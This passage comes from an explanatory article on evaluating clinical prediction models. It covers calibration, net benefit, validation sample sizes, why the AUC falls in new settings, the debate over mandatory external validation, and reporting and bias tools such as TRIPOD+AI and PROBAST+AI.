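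Researchers often skip most of step 2 and use whatever data they already have. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a research cohort that includes only people aged 40 to 69. Validating a model there doesn't show how accurate it is for younger or older patients.

For calibration, researchers plot observed against predicted risk as a smooth curve and summarise the agreement in two numbers. The O/E ratio is the observed number of outcomes divided by the number the model predicted. The calibration slope is the value of b when researchers fit this equation to the validation patients:

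log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is typical of an overfitted model.

Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted it to 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died, and tested it on 38,642 others from the same trial. The AUC was 0.81 and the O/E ratio 1.01, but the slope was only 0.72, because the model overestimated risks above about 20%. Dividing the patients into ten equal groups, a common way to check calibration, would have hidden much of this overestimation, since nine of the groups had predicted risks below 20%. In a second example, a model that predicts the return of breast cancer had a slope of 1.10 but an O/E ratio of 1.27, so its predicted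 risks were too low overall.

Clinical usefulness depends on what doctors do with the predictions. The usual measure is net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × z/(1 − z)

Here n is the number of patients, z is the risk at which doctors treat, and TP and FP are the numbers of treated patients with and without the outcome. At a threshold of 10%, each unnecessary treatment counts one-ninth as much as each correct one. Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, and the model flags 300 patients, including 100 of the 120. Its net benefit is 0.100 − 0.200/9 = 0.078. Treating everyone gives 0.120 − 0.880/9 = 0.022, and treating no one gives 0.

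A decision curve shows these comparisons over a range of thresholds. The heart attack model did better than both treating everyone and treating no one at every threshold below 44%, despite its poor slope. Its errors were mainly at high risks, where a more accurate figure would probably not change the treatment.

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) consider four results essential to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome.

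### How many patients a validation needs

An older rule of thumb for external validation is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. They advise researchers to decide how narrow the confidence interval for each performance measure should be, calculate the sample size each requires, and use the largest.

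Their example model predicts whether adults admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate in hospital. They expected 43% of patients to deteriorate and an AUC of 0.77. They wanted 95% intervals no wider than 0.1 for the AUC and 0.3 for the calibration slope.

| Measure | Patients needed | Patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 347 | 149 |
| O/E ratio | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 949 | 408 |
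| Net benefit at a threshold of 10% | 38 | 16 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 30% | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs at least 949 patients, whereas the rule of 100 would require only 233. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, the observed risk at a given predicted risk varied between samples by about 20 to 25 percentage points with 233 patients, and mostly by 5 to 15 points with 949. If the patients are more alike than expected, estimating the calibration slope requires a larger sample still.

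For the AUC, Riley and colleagues use this standard error, where C is the AUC, N the number of patients and φ the proportion with the outcome:

SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / (N² × φ(1 − φ))

With 100 patients in each group and a true AUC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.031. About 95% of such studies would report an AUC between 0.74 and 0.86, so a single study could show a drop of 0.05 by chance.

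These intervals treat the model as fixed. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) adds the uncertainty that comes from the development sample, since the same method applied to other patients would have produced a somewhat different model. In its case study, development uncertainty made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score but 78% for the calibration slope, so more validation patients would have made the slope only slightly more certain. Including this uncertainty widens the interval, and the wider interval helps readers judge the strength of the evidence behind a model. A hospital that only wants to know how the existing model performs can use the ordinary interval.

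### How much performance changes

*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent and reveals worse prognostic discrimination* (2015), by Siontis and colleagues, followed 127 new models and found external validations for 32. The median change in AUC on external validation was −0.05. The AUC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 models and did not rise by that much in any. Developers do not always correct their published AUC fully for overfitting, so the median drop does not measure how much cross-validation overstates the AUC.

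The average also hides large differences between settings. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 models from a registry of heart and stroke models at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. They assumed that each model's true AUC varies between settings around that model's own average, with standard deviation τ. Across the 469 models, τ averaged 0.055.

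If τ, the standard deviation of the true AUC across settings, is 0.05, the 95% prediction interval for a new setting extends at least 0.1 above and below the average AUC. A model with an average AUC of 0.70 could have an AUC of 0.60 at one hospital and 0.80 at another. More validations make the estimate of the average more precise but do not reduce τ. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, had 83 validations in the registry, but its AUC at another hospital was still uncertain.

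The preprint of this study, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024), shows how misleading a first validation can be. Other researchers tested CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina, a year after its development and reported an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87). In the next eight validations, the AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.81. The average over all nine was 0.69, and the prediction interval for a new setting was 0.50 to 0.89.

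Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend combining a model's own results with the registry's results for other models. The average AUC in the registry was 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between models. After CRUSADE's first validation, a rough calculation with these figures and τ = 0.055 would have given an expected AUC of 0.78 in a new setting, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.92. That interval is much wider than the published one and includes the later average.

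The models in the registry date from 1990 to 2015 and all concern heart disease and stroke, so τ may differ in other fields. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of 34 reports, found an average AUC of 0.913 with a prediction interval of 0.66 to 0.98. That interval also reflects differences between models, so it is not directly comparable to the Tufts results.

### Why the AUC can fall when cross-validation was right

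Suppose a logistic model predicts every patient's risk exactly, both at the development hospital and elsewhere. Suppose also that the outcome is rare and that the predicted log-odds x are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. Small risks are nearly proportional to eˣ, so the distribution of x among patients with the outcome is close to the original distribution weighted by eˣ. That weighted distribution is also normal with standard deviation s, but its mean is m + s². Patients without the outcome have almost the original distribution.

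The difference in log-odds between a random patient with the outcome and a random patient without it has mean s² and standard deviation s√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC ≈ Φ(s²/(s√2)) = Φ(s/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is 0.80 when s = 1.2 and 0.71 when s = 0.8. If the median risk is 1%, 95% of patients have risks between about 0.1% and 10% when s = 1.2, and between about 0.2% and 5% when s = 0.8. Moving this model from the first hospital to the second would lower its AUC by 0.09, even though every prediction would still be correct and the cross-validation was unbiased. For common outcomes, the AUC is somewhat lower than the formula gives, but it depends on the spread of risk in the same way.

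A wider range of patients in the validation sample raises the AUC, which can hide a fault in the cross-validation. If leakage had raised the cross-validated AUC at the second hospital from 0.71 to 0.75, validation at the first hospital could still give 0.80, and the inflated estimate would look too low.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the validation data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the validation data's narrower case mix. Those data came from clinical trials, which often exclude many kinds of patient.

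The table lists the main explanations for a fall in AUC and a way to check each.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The cross-validation was biased | Test the model on new patients at the development hospital, under the same conditions |
| The new patients differ less in risk | Calculate the AUC expected if the predicted risks were correct |
| Measurements, definitions or treatments differ | Compare the definitions, refit the model to the new data and see whether its coefficients change |
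| Chance | Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two AUCs |
| Selective publication | Look for registered but unpublished validations |

Statisticians call the expected AUC in the second row the model-based AUC. They calculate it from the new patients' predicted risks, without using their outcomes. Suppose the cross-validated AUC was 0.80, and in the new data the model-based AUC is 0.74 and the observed AUC is 0.70. Case mix then explains 0.06 of the fall, and the other 0.04 comes from chance or from predictions that are wrong for these patients. The predictions could be wrong because the model is overfitted or because the hospitals really differ. Testing the model on new patients at the original hospital helps to separate these two causes. If the model were overfitted and cross-validation had missed it, the AUC would fall there too. If the AUC stays close to 0.80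 there, the new setting is the more likely cause.

Differences in measurement can be hard to see in a dataset. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, in which differences between the examining clinicians accounted for about 20% of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy. A later survey showed that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

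Selection can distort the average fall in AUC in either direction. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that mostly favourable validations get published, which would make the published fall too small. But researchers may prefer to validate models with unusually high AUCs, some of which were partly due to luck. Those AUCs would tend to fall in new data even if every cross-validation had been unbiased.

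### Fourteen validations of one model

*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) shows how much the choice of validation data matters. The model uses six predictors to predict recovery after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The researchers had data on 11,931 patients from 14 trials and hospital registries. They ran leave-site-out cross-validation, omitting one study at a time and treating it as if it were the only external validation.

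The AUC in the full data was 0.77 after correction for overfitting. Across the 14 validations, it averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, and the calibration slopes ranged from 0.53 to 1.31. A team with only one of these validations could have concluded that the model performed better than its developers had reported or that it was almost useless, depending on which one it had.

The table gives the observed and model-based AUCs for five studies with low results.

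| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IMASH | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Leeds | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ISAT | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| IHAST | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| HHU | 0.73 | 0.71 |

In the last three studies, the model did about as well as anyone could expect with those patients. ISAT excluded 90% of the patients it screened, and IHAST had no patients in poor condition on admission. Case mix can't explain the result in IMASH, where the patients varied enough to allow an AUC of 0.78. In Leeds, the 95% interval for the observed AUC ran from 0.52 to 0.79, so chance could explain the whole difference from 0.77.

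The article attributes the results in IMASH and Leeds to case mix, and those in IHAST and HHU to miscalibration. This appears to reverse the usual meaning of the model-based AUC, which already takes the case mix of the new patients into account. Some of the 14 studies had not recorded every predictor. The researchers filled in the missing values using all the studies together, which may have overstated the model's performance in those studies.

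### How often researchers validate models

*External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) followed a random sample of 109 articles that presented regression-based models between 1995 and 2020. Researchers had externally validated 18 of the models (17%) after publication. Including validations in the original articles raises the figure to 23%. The search ended in early 2022, which left little time for anyone to validate the newest models, but the estimated chance of a validation within ten years was only 16% even after allowing for this.

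External validation is more common in some medical fields. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population*, a review published in 2016, found that 36% of models had an external validation and 19% had one by independent researchers.

Models can reach clinics without validation. Arshi and colleagues also surveyed developers, who replied about 34 models. The developers reported that clinicians had used 17 of these models, only four of which were externally validated after publication. Developers with a model in use may have been more likely to reply, so the true share in use could be lower than half.

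Only one of the 109 models had a published study of its effect on care. External validation cannot replace such a study, because it compares predictions with outcomes and does not show whether patients do better when doctors see the predictions. Even a net benefit calculation assumes that doctors follow the threshold and that treatment works as expected.

### The dispute over whether to require it

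Methodological guidelines recommend external validation before clinical use, and some journals refuse to publish a new model without it. This is sensible because leakage is hard to detect from an article and developers have an interest in good results. An independent group can find problems, as the University of Michigan did when it tested the Epic sepsis model.

La Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues reply in *Don't be misled* that external validation is often neither sufficient nor required before a model goes into use. They encourage it in general, but say that it does not give a licence for use and that one validation may be too few. According to the first article in the *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* series, a new model may not need immediate external validation if the development data are large and represent the target patients, the measurements match those in practice,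 and the internal validation was sound.

That article also calls the journals' rule outdated and argues that it encourages developers to use small, unsuitable samples, or to split their own data and call one part external. In 2023, Van Calster and colleagues added that the rule may also lead developers to report only a setting where the model did well. An earlier letter responding to Siontis and colleagues was titled "External validation is only needed when prediction models are worth it", and they replied that validation should become more rigorous, not less.

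The argument for an exemption is strongest for a hospital that builds a model for its own patients and runs it silently before use, and weaker for a company that sells a model to hospitals that supplied none of the development data. The exemption also depends on the internal validation being sound. Developers who have overlooked a data leak will believe their validation was sound, so outsiders need either full access to the data and code or a test of their own.

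Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that no model is validated once and for all, because patients, measurements and care differ between places and change over time. In their view, even dozens of good results don't guarantee that a model will perform well at the next hospital. They therefore call for more validation, including a local study before a hospital adopts a model and monitoring afterwards, although their standard, taken literally, would rule out every model.

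A hospital can base its decision about a model on the prediction interval instead of asking whether the model is "valid". Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that was tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The prediction interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E). At a new hospital, the model would probably rank patients better than chance, but its predicted risks could be about four times too high or only about half as high as they should be. Doctors there would need to check those risks, and probably correct them, before relying on them.

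In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef and colleagues argued instead that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards. This directly measures how well the model works on that hospital's patients and can detect drift. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also emphasize the importance of testing a model where doctors will use it.

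However, recurring local validation could miss a substantial decline in performance for months. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 eligible patients a year, 5% of whom have the outcome, and the model's true AUC is 0.80. By the standard-error formula above, a yearly test would measure the AUC to within about 0.04, but a quarterly test only to within about 0.09. Monitoring missing inputs and the number of alerts can reveal some problems sooner, since neither requires waiting for outcomes.

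If doctors act on a useful model's warnings and prevent some of the predicted outcomes, a later test can also make the model appear to overestimate risk. A hospital can avoid this by withholding the predictions for some patients.

A hospital also cannot rely on local testing to choose which models to try, because more than 400 exist for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone and few hospitals could test even ten of them properly. External validations at other hospitals are more useful for this choice, especially if they cover many settings and report calibration. Once the hospital has chosen a model, local tests can help it decide whether to start using the model, correct its predicted risks or stop using it. A hospital with few cases can combine its own results with those from elsewhere, giving its own more weight as it sees more patients.

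## Reporting standards and tools for judging bias

Readers can check a study for the faults described so far only if the article gives enough detail. Reporting guidelines address this by listing what authors must disclose, however well they conducted the study. A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that helps readers judge whether a study's methods could have made its performance estimate systematically wrong. Authors who report using data from all their patients to choose predictors before cross-validation have followed the guideline, but a reader using the tool should still rate the study's risk of bias as higher.

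Suppose an article describes its testing only as "We used 10-fold cross-validation on 5,000 scans." The scans came from 1,250 patients at five hospitals. The analyst selected predictors using all the scans, then assigned the scans to folds at random. The article's sentence is true but leaves out these details, and the performance estimate will probably be too high for new patients, even at the same five hospitals.

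### TRIPOD+AI

The main guideline for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). The first version, from 2015, dealt mainly with regression. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a checklist for both regression and machine learning. The checklist has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems. The table paraphrases the ones most relevant to cross-validation.

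| Item | What authors report | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 5a | Data sources for development and evaluation, and how representative they are | Study patients unlike the intended ones |
| 5b | Dates of recruitment and follow-up | Change over time |
| 6a | Setting, with the number and location of centres | Differences between hospitals |
| 7, 12b | Preparation and rescaling of the data | Preparation before the split |
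| 9a | Any selection of predictors before model building | Selection using held-out patients |
| 9b | How and when staff measured each predictor | Predictors recorded too late |
| 12a | How the authors used the data, including any partition | Test data reused in development |
| 12c | All model-building steps, tuning and internal validation | Tuning on the folds that give the estimate |
| 12d | Whether and how the authors examined differences between clusters, such as hospitals | An average that hides poor results at some hospitals |
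| 13 | Any method for handling a rare outcome | Oversampling before the split |
| 16 | Differences between development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors | A changed case mix or definition |
| 20a, 21 | Numbers of participants and outcomes, overall and in each analysis | Several records from one patient |

The sentence about 5,000 scans covers only the internal-validation part of item 12c. Items 20a and 21 would do the most to reveal the repeated scans, because the paper would have to report 1,250 patients alongside the 5,000 scans. A reader could then ask whether each patient's scans were kept in the same fold.

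The main checklist has no item that explicitly requires authors to report the unit of splitting, although according to its glossary, training and evaluation data should have no participants in common. Under item 12c, authors can likewise list imputation, selection and tuning without reporting which of these they did inside the folds.

### TRIPOD-Cluster

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (TRIPOD-Cluster, 2023) extends TRIPOD with a 19-item checklist for studies that combine patients from several hospitals, regions or earlier studies. Authors report the number of clusters (item 10a) and, where applicable, describe the patients, dates, sample size and outcomes for each data source (10b). They explain how they handled differences between clusters in the model's coefficients (8c) and performance (8f). They report performance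 with an uncertainty interval, overall and for each cluster (13a).

Under these items, the scan study would have to report that it covered five hospitals. The outcome counts for each hospital would let readers calculate the AUC of a model that uses only the patient's hospital, and compare it with the published AUC. Separate results for each hospital would show how well the study's model ranks patients within a hospital.

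TRIPOD-Cluster does not cover repeated measurements of the same person, so following it would not reveal that the study had about four scans per patient. If researchers ignored clustering, for instance because nobody recorded which hospital each patient attended, they should say so and use the general checklist.

These details also help readers interpret labels such as "independent test set", which authors sometimes use for a random part of their own data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls "independent" a misnomer here because both parts come from the same source. It also warns that researchers can repeat a random split until they get a result they like. The companion paper to TRIPOD-Cluster explains that in a large dataset, the two parts differ only by chance, so the test is weak.

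### PROBAST+AI

PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool), published in 2019, had 20 questions. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 34, with 16 on the quality of a model's development and 18 on the risk of bias in its evaluation. The earlier version had combined these two issues, but a model can be poorly developed and still have a sound evaluation, or the reverse.

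An assessor works through four steps.

1. The assessor specifies the intended use, including the patients, outcome, timing and setting.
2. The assessor decides whether the study develops a model, evaluates one or does both.
3. The assessor answers the questions in four domains (participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis) and rates each domain low, high or unclear. The possible answers run from "yes" to "no" and include "no information".
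4. The assessor combines the domain ratings into an overall judgement.

A single "no" does not automatically make the rating high, because the assessor has to judge how much the fault matters. Several of the evaluation questions correspond to causes of optimism in cross-validation:

- **Question 2.4:** whether the predictors would be available when clinicians use the model. A "no" points to predictors recorded too late.
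- **Question 4.4:** whether researchers who corrected for a rare outcome evaluated the model on data without that correction. Oversampling before the split fails this test.
- **Question 4.5:** whether there is evidence that researchers who split their data avoided leakage.
- **Question 4.6:** whether researchers who used resampling repeated every development step within it. Selecting predictors on the whole dataset fails this test.

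For the study of 5,000 scans, an assessor could confirm only that the researchers did not test the model solely on its training data. The assessor would answer "no information" to questions 2.4 and 4.6, and could not tell from the number of scans whether there were enough patients or outcomes. The assessor would probably rate the risk of bias as unclear. If the researchers disclosed that they had used all the scans to select predictors, the answer to question 4.6 would be "no".

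An assessor could still miss the repeated scans. Read literally, question 4.5 applies to studies that split their data into training and test sets, and question 4.6 to studies that use resampling, such as cross-validation. If the researchers had repeated every step within folds split by scan, the answer to question 4.6 would be "yes", even though the same patients were in both the training and test data. According to the glossary, participants should not overlap, so a careful assessor would also apply question 4.5 to the folds.

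PROBAST+AI separately rates applicability, which is how well the study matches the assessor's purpose. Patient-wise cross-validation at five hospitals may give an unbiased estimate for those hospitals. A doctor at a sixth hospital could accept that estimate and still rate concern about applicability as high.

Moons and colleagues allow a study without external validation to receive a low risk-of-bias rating if the researchers developed the model on a large dataset and validated it internally, and if the other three domains raise little concern. An assessor should judge the dataset's size by the number of patients and outcomes, because 5,000 scans from 1,250 patients can sound like much more evidence than they are.

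### REFORMS and model info sheets

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a 32-item checklist for any field that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The 2024 journal version also has 32 questions but describes them as recommendations instead of reporting standards. The checklist supplements medical guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI.

REFORMS deals with repeated scans more directly than the medical checklists do. Under item 3e, authors report the number of individuals separately from the number of rows if one person can appear in several rows. Under item 6b, they explain how they handled dependence or duplicates between training and test data, for example by keeping each patient's samples together. The scan study would have to report that it did not keep each patient's samples together.

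Other items cover the remaining causes. Authors justify their claims that preprocessing and modelling used only training data (6a) and that every predictor is legitimate (6c). They describe the folds and the tuning method (5c and 5e), and explain how they calculated uncertainty (7b). They also name the settings where they do not expect their findings to hold (8b), which for the scan study might include every other hospital.

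In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) present a model info sheet with 21 questions based on the eight types of leakage in their survey. Researchers use the sheet to explain in writing why their model has none of these types of leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. This exception is close to the condition under which cross-validation is unbiased. In the scan study, it would cover the shared hospitals if the claim was about those hospitals' future patients, but it would not cover the shared patients.

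The argument in an info sheet can be convincing and still be wrong. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, a study of brain-scan models, notes that outsiders may be unable to verify an info sheet when researchers cannot share the data. It advises researchers with a surprising result to ask a colleague to read the code, or to repeat the analysis on synthetic data.

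### How well studies follow the standards

Reporting was still poor years after the first TRIPOD checklist. Moons and colleagues carried out a series of reviews of prediction models, some in cancer and others across health care. They report that most studies of AI models had poor methods and reporting, and that both model development and evaluation were at high risk of bias. Common reasons were small samples, poor handling of missing data, failure to deal with overfitting and inadequate measurement of performance. A high-risk rating does not establish that a study overstated performance, or by how much, because bias can also make an estimate too low.

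Reviews of particular fields give some idea of how common poor reporting and weak validation are. Of the 220 ECG studies that Bdir and colleagues reviewed, 36% did not specify the split. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes, 45 of which gave no evidence beyond how well the model fitted its own training data. The companion paper to TRIPOD-Cluster cites a review of COVID-19 models in which 79% of the published validations had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. These reviews covered different topics and periods, so they cannot show whether reporting is improving.

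Reviewers need to score articles in the same way to compare the completeness of reporting across medical fields. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents an updated scoring system intended to make this comparison possible.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, provides some evidence that a checklist can change behaviour. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require sharing these materials, and the proportion rose to over 75%. There was no comparison group, and attitudes to sharing may have been changing anyway. Sharing makes errors easier to find, but an increase in sharing does not prove that the analyses were better.

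Promises to share data later seem to be much less effective. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study of 1,792 papers in open-access biomedical journals whose authors had said they would provide data on request. For 1,669 (93%), the authors did not provide the data.

Expert agreement largely determined the contents of TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI. TRIPOD+AI generally kept an item after the first survey round if at least 70% of respondents considered it desirable or essential. PROBAST+AI used a threshold of 80% agreement. This process can identify what specialists want to know, but it does not test whether using either tool makes cross-validated estimates more accurate.

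### A completed checklist and a flawed analysis

Critics object that authors can complete every item on a checklist and still publish a biased estimate. This is true of TRIPOD+AI by design, since Collins and colleagues write that it does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. They refer readers to PROBAST for judging quality.

The study of fear of reinjury by Karbalaie and colleagues recommends patient-wise validation and comes with a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist. But the researchers chose the movement features before any cross-validation, possibly using data from the people they later tested the model on, so an assessor might answer "probably no" to question 4.6 of PROBAST+AI.

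The researchers' description of how they chose the features was still useful, because without it readers could not see the possible problem.

Some errors are visible only in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most reviews of leakage examine articles but not the code behind them, so they probably miss cases. Written descriptions are often incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone, which failed for 93. Checking code takes a lot of work. The editors of a special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

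Keeping the test data away from the developers is a more reliable safeguard. In prediction competitions, an outside party holds the test set until the end, so entrants cannot use it to select predictors. Medical researchers can likewise ask someone outside the team to withhold some patients' data until the model is final. This prevents accidental reuse of the test data, but the custodian still has to separate patients or hospitals correctly. A predictor recorded after the time when the model would make its prediction would also be just as misleading in the withheld data.

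In their 2026 editorial, Cabitza and colleagues call on leading journals to go beyond disclosure and require external validation on sufficiently large independent datasets, tests in varied clinical settings, and reports of calibration and uncertainty. Compulsory external validation would make it harder to publish a model supported only by cross-validation with data leakage. It would also bring back the problems of a single external validation, whose result depends heavily on the hospital chosen.

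### What regulators ask for

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that training and test data should be independent, and that developers should consider every possible source of dependence, including patients, sites and how staff acquired the data. Many articles use "independent test set" in a narrower sense. A random split of the 5,000 scans would not meet the principle, and a patient-wise split would still leave the shared hospitals and scanners to consider.

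In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should include in applications for AI-enabled device software. It covers how companies manage development and test data and how they validate performance. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so companies can propose another way of meeting the legal requirements.

Moons and colleagues suggest that clinical reviewers at regulators such as the FDA use PROBAST+AI when a company applies for approval of software built around a prediction model. But regulators review only some of the models in use. In 2025, Moons and colleagues described the use of prediction models in health care as largely unregulated. Hospitals and readers therefore often have to judge a model from its published methods.

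### A model methods paragraph

One paragraph can give readers most of what they need to judge a cross-validated estimate. The invented study described below also has 5,000 scans from 1,250 patients at five hospitals. Its researchers intend the model for other hospitals, so they split the data by hospital. They could split by patient if they intended the model only for future patients at the same five hospitals. Collins and colleagues allow authors to move details to supplementary material when a journal's word limit is too tight.

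> Our model estimates the probability that an adult newly referred with a lung nodule will be found to have lung cancer within 12 months. Radiologists will use it when they open the patient's first scan, at hospitals that did not supply our data. We used 5,000 scans from 1,250 patients, 250 from each of five hospitals, and 210 of these patients were found to have lung cancer within 12 months of their first scan. The scans date from January 2016 to December 2023, and follow-up ended in December 2024. We excluded scans made after a diagnosis and used only predictor values stored before the radiologist opened the scan. We held out each hospital in turn, trained on all eligible scans from the other four, and tested on the first scan of each held-out patient. We used national patient numbers to confirm that nobody had scans at more than one hospital. We chose the model's penalty by leaving out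 each of the four training hospitals in turn. In every training set, including those used for tuning, we repeated the imputation, scaling and selection of predictors without using the held-out data. We did not oversample or use a pretrained network, and we changed nothing after seeing the results from the held-out hospitals. To examine change over time, we also trained a model on scans from before the end of December 2020 and tested it on patients first scanned in 2022 or 2023. The gap ensured that every training outcome was known before the test period began. We report the AUC and a calibration curve for each hospital, with 95% confidence intervals from resampling patients, and a 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a new hospital, which is imprecise because we had only five hospitals. Finally, we repeated the tuning and refitted the model on all 1,250 patients. We have not tested this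 final model on any other patients.
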